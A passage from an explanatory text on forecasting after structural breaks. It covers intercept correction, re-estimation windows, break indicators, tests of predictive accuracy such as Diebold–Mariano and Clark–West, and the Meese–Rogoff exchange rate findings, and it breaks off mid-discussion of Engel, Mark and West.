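A covariate model recovers from a location shift when its forecasts start to follow the new mean. A forecaster can speed this up by adding recent errors to the forecast, modelling changes instead of levels, re-estimating on recent data, adding a term for the break, or averaging with the naive forecast. None of these removes the first error after an unforeseen break, and each usually makes forecasts less accurate when nothing has changed.

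### Adding the latest error

Attendance at the museum by the cruise port again follows $y_t = 5 + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 2x_t + \varepsilon_t$. The shocks and the ship count each have a variance of 1, and a berth schedule gives the next count in advance. When the entry charge lowers the constant from 5 to 2, mean attendance eventually falls by 6 thousand, and the old model's forecasts are too high by 3 thousand a quarter on average.

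Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Once the charge is in force, the model's latest error is $-3 + \varepsilon_T$ and its next one would be $-3 + \varepsilon_{T+1}$. The corrected forecast's error is the difference between them:

$$(-3 + \varepsilon_{T+1}) - (-3 + \varepsilon_T) = \varepsilon_{T+1} - \varepsilon_T$$

The correction removes the bias but doubles the variance to 2. It doubles the variance even without a break, when there is no bias to remove, so it improves the forecast only if the constant has shifted by more than one standard deviation of the shocks.

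The table compares this correction with a milder one, which adds the average of the last four errors, and with a 50:50 average of the uncorrected and naive forecasts. Before the break, the MSFE equals the error variance.

| Forecast | Error variance | Bias, quarter 1 | Bias, quarter 2 | Bias, quarter 4 | MSFE, quarter 2 | MSFE, quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate model, uncorrected | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 10 | 10 |
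| Plus latest error | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plus average of last four errors | 1.25 | −3 | −2.25 | −0.75 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Naive | 6.67 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.38 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| 50:50 average | 2.42 | −3 | −2.25 | −1.69 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The forecaster can also add only a fraction $w$ of the latest error to the forecast. If the constant has shifted by $\delta$, the best fraction is $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.9 for the entry charge. But the forecaster seldom knows $\delta$.

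Intercept correction can work even when a slope changes instead of the constant. If larger ships raise the effect of each ship from 2 to 2.5 thousand visitors, the uncorrected model has an MSFE of about 26. The correction cuts it to 2.5 from the second quarter on.

One-off events are more of a problem. Suppose the port museum holds a free-entry week like the earlier one, with 4 thousand extra visitors. The uncorrected model's next forecast is 2 thousand too high, and the correction adds the full error of 4 thousand, making it 6 thousand too high. The corrected forecast after that is 2 thousand too low. With this correction, the event adds $16 + 36 + 4 = 56$ to the sum of squared errors, compared with 20 for the uncorrected model and 26 for the correction that averages four errors.

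For forecasts several periods ahead, the forecaster must also decide how long to keep adding the error. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) compares adding it at every step, adding it only at the first, and letting it taper off. If nothing has changed, none of these causes bias, but adding the error at every step more than doubles the forecast-error variance beyond the first step. In the port example, the variance at long horizons rises from 1.33 to 5.33. After the entry charge, adding the error at every step is still better, because the uncorrected forecast is eventually 6 thousand too high, which raises its MSFE to 37.3.

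Clements and Hendry tested the corrections on a model of UK earnings, prices and unemployment that included a long-run link between the three. They fitted it to data up to 1979 and forecast the years to early 1993, when that link appeared to change. The results for the level of earnings, in per cent, were as follows:

| Forecasts of UK earnings | Bias, 1 quarter | Standard deviation, 1 quarter | Bias, 12 quarters | Standard deviation, 12 quarters |
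|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.9 | 1.4 | −8.9 | 3.7 |
| Latest error, first step only | −0.1 | 1.2 | −8.7 | 3.8 |
| Latest error, every step | −0.1 | 1.2 | −3.2 | 12.2 |
| Average of last four errors, every step | −0.2 | 1.1 | −4.1 | 8.0 |
| Vector autoregression in changes | −0.4 | 1.2 | −7.0 | 2.8 |

Adding the latest error roughly halved the MSFE one quarter ahead. The standard deviation fell instead of rising, probably because the long-run link kept drifting during the 1980s and the correction followed it. Twelve quarters ahead, adding the latest error at every step removed most of the bias but raised the MSFE by about 70%. The four-error average lowered the MSFE by 13%, and the vector autoregression in changes, which ignores the long-run link, did better still.

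### Differencing the fitted model

Another remedy is to subtract last quarter's equation from this quarter's. The constant cancels, whatever its value, and the forecast becomes

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = y_T + 0.5\,(y_T - y_{T-1}) + 2\,(x_{T+1} - x_T)$$

This forecast is the same as the one that adds the latest error. That error is $y_T - 5 - 0.5\,y_{T-1} - 2x_T$, and adding it to the uncorrected forecast, $5 + 0.5\,y_T + 2x_{T+1}$, gives the same expression. The two methods also agree at longer horizons if the forecaster adds that error at every step, so they have the same drawbacks.

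A forecaster who differences a fitted model keeps the coefficients estimated from the data in levels, here 0.5 and 2, whereas fitting a new model to changes means estimating the coefficients from the changes alone, as in the UK study's vector autoregression.

### Smoothing the correction

Averaging several recent errors reduces the error variance that the correction adds, but slows the recovery. With four errors, the added variance one quarter ahead falls from 1 to 0.25, but the bias takes four quarters of post-break data to disappear. The reduction is larger at long horizons, where the correction builds up. Once all four errors come from after the break, the long-horizon MSFE in the port example is 2.33, compared with 5.33 when the correction uses only the latest error.

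Martinez and colleagues likewise find that smoothing naive forecasts keeps most of the quick adaptation, reduces the extra variance, and helps most at longer horizons. They confirm this in simulations and apply the method to UK productivity and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds. In both cases it greatly reduces the persistent errors in forecasts from macroeconomic models and professional forecasters. Any method that follows recent data has an advantage when the forecasts it is compared with have such persistent errors.

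### Re-estimating on recent data

A forecaster can also give old data less weight in the estimates. A rolling window uses only the latest $m$ observations. Exponential weighting keeps every observation but multiplies its weight by $1-\lambda$ for each period of age. Averaging over windows makes one forecast for each possible starting date of the estimation window and takes the mean, so recent observations count in nearly all the forecasts and old ones in few.

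*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares these methods with an AR(1) fitted to the full sample. It also evaluates monitoring, in which the forecaster tests for a break every period and, after finding one, moves gradually to a model fitted only to later data. In the simulations, the break came at observation 110 and the forecasts covered observations 100 to 150. The paper then forecasts 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series one quarter ahead. The table gives each method's root MSFE divided by that of the full-sample AR(1), averaged across series for the real data.

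| Method | Simulated, no break | Simulated, constant rises from 0 to 1.6 | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 60-period changeover | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Averaging over windows | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
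| Exponential weights, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Exponential weights, $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

No method was best everywhere. Averaging over windows increased the forecast error by only 1% in the simulation without a break and did best on average for the UK, where a test found breaks in 33 of the 94 series. The gains were correspondingly small for the US, where the test found breaks in only 6 of the 97 series. Monitoring for breaks was safe but improved forecasts little, because tests detect breaks late. The heaviest discounting of older data was risky. For one US series, its error was almost 16 times that of the full-sample model.

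Heavy discounting of older data helps most when the mean shifts often. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2011) proves that if random shifts in the mean keep accumulating, exponential weighting has the lowest MSFE in large samples, followed by a rolling window and then averaging over windows. In the 2013 simulations of such a series, the heaviest discounting cut the root MSFE by at least 74% when the mean shifted every second period on average, but by at most 9% when it shifted once in a hundred periods.

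Even when the date of a break is known, keeping some earlier data can improve forecasts. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, explain that old observations bias the estimates but make them less variable, which helps when there are few observations after the break. Their method averages forecasts over all plausible break dates. A large break is easy to date, so the range is narrow and the forecaster discards most of the old data. More old data remain after a small break because the range is wider. The method typically did well in their simulations and in forecasting US productivity growth.

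Eklund and colleagues used no covariates in their forecasts. Short windows add more error when a model has covariates, because it has more coefficients to estimate. By the earlier approximation, estimating three coefficients adds 3% to the error variance with 100 observations and 15% with 20. If only the constant has shifted, a short window adds this error while re-estimating a covariate effect that hasn't changed. Intercept correction leaves the estimate of that effect as it is. A short window is easier to justify when the effect itself has changed.

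### Adding a term for the break

A break indicator is a covariate that equals 0 before the break and 1 afterwards. Its coefficient measures the shift in the constant, so the forecaster can still use the old data to estimate everything else. If the other coefficients are known, the estimated shift is the average of the model's errors since the break. With one observation after the entry charge, the indicator gives the same forecast as intercept correction, with an MSFE of 2. The MSFE falls to 1.5 with two observations and 1.33 with three, and approaches 1 as more arrive. If no break has happened, including an indicator adds the same variance and has no benefit.

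The forecaster has to know when the break occurred, which was easy in March 2020. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) uses Airbnb data on how far ahead guests booked before and during the pandemic. The data give the share of each month's bookings in ten lead-time groups. A Dirichlet ARMA model forecasts these shares so that they add up to one. Katz compared a model without a break term, one with a break indicator, and one in which the shift phases in along an S-shaped curve.

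The evaluation used seven forecast origins in each of four regions, from July 2020 to January 2021. One month ahead, the average error (a distance based on the ratios between shares) was 1.21 without a break term, 0.93 with the indicator and 0.92 with the gradual shift. The gradual shift's 80% intervals were much better calibrated, containing the outcome 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the indicator and 54% without a break term. Six months ahead, the indicator had the lowest error (0.66, against 0.77 for the gradual shift and 1.07 without a break term), but this comparison is based on only eight forecasts.

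The indicator also did better than the gradual shift on the length of guests' stays. Stays of four weeks or more jumped in 2020 and then partly fell back, a path that the S-shaped curve cannot fit. Over 21 forecast origins, the average errors were 0.34 without a break term, 0.21 with the indicator and 0.25 with the gradual shift. Katz did not include a naive forecast, so the results show that adding a break term improves the model, but not whether it then beats a naive forecast.

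When the break dates are unknown, a forecaster can estimate the process that generates breaks, including the chance of another one. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compared eight such models with simpler ones, mainly autoregressions fitted to rolling windows or to all past data. It used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. A break model had the lowest root MSFE one period ahead for 85% of the quarterly series and 67% of the monthly ones. But the best break model and the best simple model usually differed by less than 5%, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

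The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored the full predictive distributions, using the probability each model had given to the actual outcome. The simpler models did better for about 80% of the quarterly series and almost all the monthly ones. In the series they examined closely, the variance of the shocks had changed more than the persistence. That may explain why modelling the breaks did little for the point forecasts, since a change in variance alone does not bias them.

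### Averaging with a naive forecast

Once the naive forecast has adapted, the 50:50 average in the port example has half the covariate model's bias. The remaining bias of −1.5 lasts as long as the forecaster keeps the old constant. The average's error variance is $(1 + 6.67 + 2)/4 = 2.42$, where 1 and 6.67 are the error variances of the two forecasts and 2 is twice the covariance of their errors. The covariance is 1 because both errors contain the same new shock. After a shift in the mean, intercept correction has a smaller bias and a lower variance than this average.

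Averaging the corrected model's forecast with the naive forecast is more useful as protection against a covariate that stops predicting the outcome, though it is less accurate while the covariate still works. Suppose the cruise lines start taking their passengers straight to another town, so ships no longer bring visitors. Intercept correction removes the bias, but the model still responds to every change in the ship count. After attendance has settled, the corrected model's MSFE is 10, compared with 1.3 for the naive forecast and 3.6 for a 50:50 average of the two. While ships still bring visitors, the same average has an MSFE of 2.9, compared with 2 for the corrected model.

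### What remains of the covariate

All these remedies make the forecast depend more on recent attendance, but the differenced equation also uses information that the naive forecast leaves out. It adds to the naive forecast, $y_T$, half of the latest change in attendance and 2 thousand visitors for each additional ship expected next quarter. It drops the old average attendance but keeps the full effect of a change in the covariate. If the berth schedule shows 15 ships after a quarter with 10, the corrected model raises its forecast by 10 thousand before any of the extra visitors arrive. With the ship counts known, its MSFE is 2, compared with 6.7 for the naive forecast.

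Averaging the covariate model's forecast equally with the naive forecast halves the effect of ships, so 5 additional ships add 5 thousand visitors to the forecast instead of 10 thousand. Re-estimating the model on recent data estimates the effect from those data alone.

If the forecaster has no berth schedule and uses the latest ship count as the forecast of the next one, the forecast of $x_{T+1} - x_T$ is zero and the covariate drops out of the corrected forecast. The MSFE is then 10, which is worse than the naive forecast. Predicting the average number of ships instead gives an MSFE of 6, slightly better than the naive forecast, because an unusually busy or quiet quarter at the port will probably not be repeated. After correction, a covariate therefore helps only to the extent that the forecaster can predict its changes.

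## How do you test whether a covariate model has beaten the baseline?

The standard method is to repeat the forecaster's task on past dates. The researcher fixes the rules, makes each forecast using only information available at the time, and then checks whether the difference between the two models' errors is larger than chance would produce. A mistake at any of these steps can make a useless covariate look valuable.

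### Setting up the test

The researcher should choose the baseline, the horizon and the error measure before seeing any results. The museum's exhibition model beat the naive forecast but lost to the seasonal naive forecast, so someone who chose the baseline afterwards could report either result. 4Cast Lab, the forecasting program that Gogas describes, avoids this by using only data from before the test period to choose between the naive forecast and the historical mean.

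The next decision is when to start the test period. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, explain that an early start gives more forecasts to compare but leaves fewer observations for the first estimates. Researchers have used ratios of forecasts to initial observations ranging from 0.05 to 10.

At each forecast origin, the researcher re-estimates the model on all the data so far (a recursive scheme) or on a fixed-length window of recent data (a rolling scheme). Some studies estimate the model only once. After a location shift, estimating only once makes an AR(1) look worse than it would in practice, because a real forecaster would eventually update the old mean.

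Choosing covariates is part of estimation, so the researcher has to repeat it using only past data. Gogas tested this on a two-class classification task with 80 observations and 120 covariates of pure noise, where guessing would score 0.50. The scores came from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the training data and tests it on another part. Selecting the covariates once, on all the training data, gave a score of 0.77, while repeating the selection within each round gave 0.42.

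When a model predicts inflation twelve months ahead, the researcher can estimate it using only covariate values that are at least twelve months old, because the outcomes that go with later values have not happened yet.

Ex-post forecasts use the covariate's actual future values. This is a form of leakage, because the forecast relies on information from after the forecast origin. For the port museum before the new terminal opened, a test with realised ship counts would give a relative MSFE of 0.2 against the AR(1), but a forecaster who had no berth schedule and used the latest count would have had 1.8. Realised values are fair only if the forecaster would have known them, or if the researcher wants to favour the model, as Meese and Rogoff did in their 1983 study of exchange rates.

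Data revisions cause a less obvious leak, which researchers avoid by using archives that preserve each release as it first appeared. They also have to choose which release to score forecasts against, and Rossi uses the second revision for inflation. Revisions can also affect the significance tests, and *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) adapts the tests to allow for them.

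### The Diebold–Mariano test

One forecast will nearly always have a lower MSFE than another in any given sample, even if the two are equally good. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed a test of whether the difference could be luck. For each period, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the baseline's:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error:

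$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{se}(\bar d)}$$

In the first museum's third year, the naive errors were 2, 2, 4 and −6, and the exhibition model's were 3, 3, 4 and 2. The differences in squared error are −5, −5, 0 and 32. They average 5.5 with a standard error of 8.9, so the test statistic is 0.62. To be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, it would have to exceed about 1.96 in a large sample, or 3.18 with only four forecasts. The apparent 37% reduction in mean squared error could therefore easily be due to chance. It comes entirely from the fourth quarter, and the naive forecast was better over the first three.

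Forecasts several periods ahead need a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring errors. When the horizon is twelve months, a shock in one month affects the errors of all twelve forecasts that span it. Ten years of these monthly forecasts give 120 errors but cover only ten separate years, so the usual standard error would be far too small.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test needs only the forecast errors, so it works for surveys and expert judgement as well as for models. It assumes only that the differences $d_t$ have a stable mean, variance and autocorrelation, and Diebold recommends plotting them to check.

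### Why a larger model is expected to lose

Many covariate models nest the baseline, meaning that they contain it as a special case. For example, a model that predicts the change in attendance from a constant and a covariate gives the naive forecast when both coefficients are zero. Even if their true values are zero, the researcher's estimates will not be exactly zero.

Write $p_t$ for the change that the model predicts. The naive error $e_{1,t}$ is the actual change, and the model's error is $e_{1,t} - p_t$, so

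$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - (e_{1,t}-p_t)^2 = 2\,e_{1,t}\,p_t - p_t^2$$

If the true coefficients are zero, $p_t$ is only estimation noise and is unrelated to the actual change. The first term then averages about zero, and the second makes the model's expected MSFE higher than the baseline's. By the earlier approximation, estimating two such coefficients from 100 observations raises the expected MSFE by about 2%.

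The Diebold–Mariano test compares the average difference with zero, so it rarely finds predictive content in a nested model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, simulated a version of the test that should wrongly favour the larger model 10% of the time, but in the median experiment it did so less than 1% of the time. It was also poor at finding real effects. In one experiment, the covariate would have lowered the MSFE by about 5% if its coefficient had been known, but the test detected the effect in only 3% of samples.

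Clark and West's remedy is to add back the squared gap between the two forecasts:

$$f_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\right]$$

The researcher divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error, as before. The test is one-sided, with a cut-off of 1.645 at the 5% level and 1.282 at the 10% level. In the experiment just described, the test detected the effect in 19% of samples.

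The following invented figures, in thousands of visitors, show the calculation over six quarters:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change (naive error) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 | |
| Change predicted by the model | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Model error | 0 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −4 | |
| Naive squared error | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Model squared error | 0 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
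| Squared gap between forecasts | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Adjusted difference $f_t$ | 18 | −6 | −4 | 18 | 4 | −6 | 4 |

The model's MSFE is 7, which is 17% higher than the naive forecast's 6. Subtracting the squared gap of 5 lowers it to 2, so the adjusted difference is $6 - 2 = 4$ in the model's favour. The standard error is 4.7 and the statistic is 0.86, which is not significant. If the same pattern repeated over 24 quarters, the statistic would rise to about 1.8 and be significant at the 5% level, even though the model's MSFE would still be 17% higher.

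### Accuracy achieved and predictive content

The two tests can disagree because they test different hypotheses. Diebold–Mariano, applied to the actual forecasts, tests whether the two methods were equally accurate, including estimation error. Clark–West tests whether the covariate would help predict the outcome if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. With a naive baseline, $f_t$ equals $2\,e_{1,t}\,p_t$, so the statistic is positive whenever the predicted and actual changes tend to have the same sign, even if the predicted changes are much too large.

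Clark and West illustrate their test with 80 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US GDP growth for 1985 to 2004. With a rolling window, an AR(1) had an MSFE of 3.89, and a model that added an index of economic activity had 3.93. The adjustment removed about 25% of the larger model's MSFE, and the statistic was 2.07. The index therefore contained information about future growth, but adding it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

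*The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting* (Rogoff and Stavrakeva, 2008) argues that researchers often misread such results as evidence that a model beats the random walk. It rechecks several prominent studies and finds cases in which the Clark–West test was highly significant but a direct comparison of MSFEs was not. Its criterion for a good forecast is a significantly lower MSFE that holds across different test periods.

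They add that a significant Clark–West result can still be useful, because it suggests that an average of the two forecasts could beat the naive one. In the six invented quarters, a 50:50 average has an MSFE of 5.25, lower than either forecast alone. The best weight on the model is the average of $e_{1,t}p_t$ divided by the average of $p_t^2$, here $2/5 = 0.4$. But this calculation uses the outcomes, and Rogoff and Stavrakeva note that a good weight is hard to find in advance.

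Diebold objects to using out-of-sample tests to decide whether a covariate belongs in a model. A full-sample test detects real effects more often because it uses every observation, while an out-of-sample test sets some aside. Diebold accepts out-of-sample comparisons mainly as a record of how forecasts performed historically. Rossi is more favourable to them because full-sample tests are more exposed to overfitting and to relationships that change. Diebold's objection has little force for a forecaster choosing between a baseline and a covariate model, because that choice depends on the historical record.

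The data may cover too short a period to show whether a covariate model beats the naive forecast. Gogas simulated series of 300 months, with the last 60 as the test period and a covariate that explained 30% of the variance in monthly changes. The covariate model was significantly better than the naive forecast in only 36% of samples under the Diebold–Mariano test, and in 85% under the Clark–West test. However, when the target and the covariates were unrelated random walks, the Clark–West test gave false positives in 13% of samples instead of the intended 5%, compared with 1% for Diebold–Mariano. A non-significant Diebold–Mariano result on five years of monthly data is therefore weak evidence that a covariate is useless.

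### When relative accuracy changes over time

An average over the whole test period can hide a change in which forecast is better. Suppose ships bring visitors to the port museum for the first 26 of 40 quarters, but not for the last 14. While ships matter, the covariate model with its latest error added has an MSFE of 2, compared with 6.7 for the naive forecast. Afterwards, the covariate model's MSFE is 10, compared with 1.3 for the naive forecast. Apart from a brief adjustment after the change, the gains and losses cancel exactly over the 40 quarters. A test on the average would find no difference, although the naive forecast is much better by the end.

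Rossi gives an example using monthly pound–dollar exchange rates since 1973. A model based on the difference between the two countries' interest rates had an MSFE of 0.0249, almost the same as the random walk's 0.0245. The model did better than the random walk in the mid-1980s but not after that. Averages can hide bias in the same way. The US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980, but a conventional test found no bias because the errors cancelled.

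Such changes also violate the Diebold–Mariano test's one assumption. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that when the mean difference in accuracy varies over time, the test rejects equal average accuracy far too rarely. In large samples it almost never rejects the hypothesis when it is true, and it can also miss real differences.

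Rossi argues against looking for these changes by testing the model's coefficients for breaks, because such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in relative forecasting performance.

They are not necessary because a covariate's usefulness also depends on how much it varies. At the port museum, each ship brings 2 thousand visitors and the ship count has a variance of 1, so knowing the count lowers the MSFE by $2^2 \times 1 = 4$, from the AR(1)'s 5 to 1. If the port adopts a more regular schedule and the variance falls to 0.25, the gain falls to 1. The relative MSFE then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though each ship still brings 2 thousand visitors.

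Breaks can leave the covariate model's advantage over the AR(1) unchanged because their effects can cancel. Suppose each ship now brings only 1.5 thousand visitors, while the forecaster still assumes 2 thousand, and other visitors keep average attendance the same. If the variance of the ship count doubles at the same time, the AR(1)'s MSFE is $1.5^2 \times 2 + 1 = 5.5$ and the covariate model's is $0.5^2 \times 2 + 1 = 1.5$. The covariate model's advantage is still 4. A test could correctly detect the break in the coefficient, but the forecaster would have no reason to change models.

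Rossi therefore recommends testing relative accuracy directly. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, provide a method for this, the fluctuation test. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the difference in squared errors for every forecast.
2. Compute a Diebold–Mariano statistic for each run of $m$ consecutive forecasts, moving the window forward one period at a time.
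3. Compare the largest statistic, ignoring its sign, with a special critical value that allows for having searched many windows.

When the model nests the baseline, Rossi first applies the Clark–West adjustment to the squared errors. In the port example, with a ten-quarter window, the average difference would be about 4.7 in the early windows and about −8.7 in the late ones. A plot of the statistics would show roughly when the naive forecast became more accurate than the covariate model.

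Giacomini and Rossi also propose a test for a single, large reversal. It compares average performance before and after each possible date. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, criticise both tests because their power can fall as the gap in performance grows. They suggest applying standard tests for structural change to the differences in squared error instead.

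A significant fluctuation test shows that one forecast was better for part of the period, but not which one to use next. For example, the interest-rate model's success in the mid-1980s would have been a poor reason to rely on it in the 1990s.

### Choosing the winner after the fact

Researchers usually try several models, and the best of them can beat the baseline by luck. In Gogas's simulations with random-walk targets, which no model can forecast better than the naive method, the best of ten models on the test data had a lower error than the naive forecast in 32% of samples. Choosing the model by cross-validation before the test period reduced this only to 21 to 25%. Also requiring a significant Diebold–Mariano result reduced it to 0 to 1%.

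Gogas's study of US unemployment shows the same problem in real data. Its ten models used only the past year's unemployment rates, but searching through sets of covariates carries the same risk. The models were trained on data from 1948 to early 2010 and forecast the period up to 2025. The table gives the square root of each MSFE, in percentage points. Gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, was the best of the ten at twelve months.

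| Months ahead | Naive | Model chosen by cross-validation | Gradient boosting | p-value allowing for all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.65 | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.71 | 2.31 | 1.47 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 1.61 | 0.12 |

Cross-validation chose a linear model at every horizon, and these models did 9 to 35% worse than the naive forecast. Gradient boosting did 19% better than the naive forecast at twelve months. A researcher who compared all ten models on the test data could have reported that result as a success, even though the original rules did not select gradient boosting.

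The last column comes from Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, which adjusts for the number of models tried. If none of the ten models were truly better than the naive forecast, a lead at least this large at twelve months would still appear about 12% of the time. The linear models' losses were not significant either, with Diebold–Mariano p-values between 0.16 and 0.35. The jump in unemployment in April 2020 dominates these errors too. Gogas treats the tree models' advantage at long horizons as a hypothesis to test on new data.

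## Have covariates beaten simple baselines for exchange rates and stock returns?

For the major currencies, covariates have rarely beaten the naive forecast at horizons of up to a year, but they have done better at horizons of several years. Since the 1990s they have explained past movements in the dollar much better, though mostly with information that a forecaster would not have had in time. For stock returns, most of the covariates published since 2008 fail to beat the historical mean once researchers add later data.

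### The Meese–Rogoff test

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three leading models of the dollar's value against the German mark, the British pound, the Japanese yen and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. All three are versions of one equation:

$$s = a_0 + a_1(m-m^*) + a_2(y-y^*) + a_3(r-r^*) + a_4(\pi-\pi^*) + a_5B + a_6B^* + u$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, and an asterisk now marks the foreign country. The covariates are the money supply $m$ and real income $y$ (both in logarithms), the short-term interest rate $r$, expected long-run inflation $\pi$ and the accumulated trade balance $B$. The flexible-price model uses only money, income and interest rates, because it assumes goods prices adjust at once. The sticky-price model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. The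 third model, the Hooper-Morton model, also includes the trade balances.

The monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff first estimated the models on data up to November 1976. They added one month at a time, re-estimated the models and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. To favour the models, they used the actual later values of the covariates, so poor forecasts of money or interest rates could not explain a failure.

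In their main versions, none of the three models had a lower root MSFE than the naive forecast at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff suspected the link between money and prices, which had become unreliable in the United States, so they also tried versions with price levels in place of money. The flexible-price model then contains only the two countries' price levels. The errors, in per cent, were as follows:

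| Currency against the dollar | Months ahead | Naive | Price levels only | Sticky prices | Sticky prices and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
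| Trade-weighted average | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted average | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Counting the six-month forecasts, the naive forecast was more accurate in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. The worst result, for the pound at twelve months, corresponds to a relative MSFE of 2.2.

Meese and Rogoff found exceptions in other versions of the models. When they measured expected inflation by the past year's inflation, the third model's error for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months was about 2 percentage points below the naive forecast's. The sticky-price model also beat the naive forecast for the yen against the mark, with a twelve-month error of 16.0% compared with 19.4%. But a version that did better for one currency or horizon usually did worse for others. Averages of two forecasts sometimes beat the naive forecast one month ahead, but no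 pair did so for more than one exchange rate. With so many versions, luck alone would produce a few scattered wins.

The naive forecast was itself inaccurate. If monthly changes were independent, its error at twelve months would be about $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.5, times its error at one month. For the yen the ratio was 4.9, which suggests that the yen trended during the test. One univariate method cut the yen's twelve-month error by 4.8 percentage points, but no univariate method improved on the naive forecast for the mark. The test period contained fewer than five non-overlapping years, so the twelve-month results are much less certain than the number of monthly forecasts implies.

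### Estimation error, shifting means or weak covariates?

The first estimates used only 45 months of data, and the full equation has seven coefficients plus seasonal terms. By the earlier approximation, estimation error in the seven coefficients alone would add about 16% to the one-step error variance.

Meese and Rogoff removed most of this estimation error in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983). They estimated only the intercept and set the other coefficients to a grid of plausible values, drawn from published research on the demand for money and on how quickly prices converge between countries. The models still failed at horizons below twelve months, so estimation error was not the main reason for their failure.

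A location shift could also explain the models' poor forecasts, since the 1970s brought two oil shocks and several changes of economic policy. When Meese and Rogoff did not allow for persistent errors, the models did much worse, especially one month ahead. Either a shift in the mean or an omitted variable that changes slowly would have this effect.

But the main versions of the exchange rate models did allow for persistent errors, which partly corrects the intercept, and estimating the models in changes did not help either. If a shifted constant had been the only problem, these remedies should have worked, as they did for the port museum. The covariates must also have had weak or changing effects, or the equation must have had the wrong form.

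Meese and Rogoff could not determine why a random walk forecast exchange rates better than their models. They pointed out that unstable parameters do not automatically explain this, and their one attempt to give recent data more weight, in a univariate model, failed.

### Why a correct model could still lose

There is also a reason to expect poor forecasts from a correct model. The price of a currency depends partly on what people expect it to be worth later. If $x_t$ summarises the economic conditions that matter, such as relative money supplies and incomes, a simple version is

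$$s_t = (1-b)\,x_t + b\,\text{E}_t[s_{t+1}]$$

where $\text{E}_t$ is the expectation given what people know today and $b$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Substituting the same equation for $s_{t+1}$, then for $s_{t+2}$ and so on, gives

$$s_t = (1-b)\left(x_t + b\,\text{E}_t[x_{t+1}] + b^2\,\text{E}_t[x_{t+2}] + \dots\right)$$

With quarterly data and $b = 0.9$, current conditions have a weight of 10%, while conditions two or more years ahead have a combined weight of 43%. The price therefore moves as soon as people learn something about the future, which leaves little movement for a forecaster to predict.

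Engel and West proved in 2005 that if $x_t$ has a unit root, $s_t$ approaches a random walk as $b$ approaches 1. This holds even if $x_t$ is not itself a random walk. Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, illustrate it with conditions whose changes are partly predictable:

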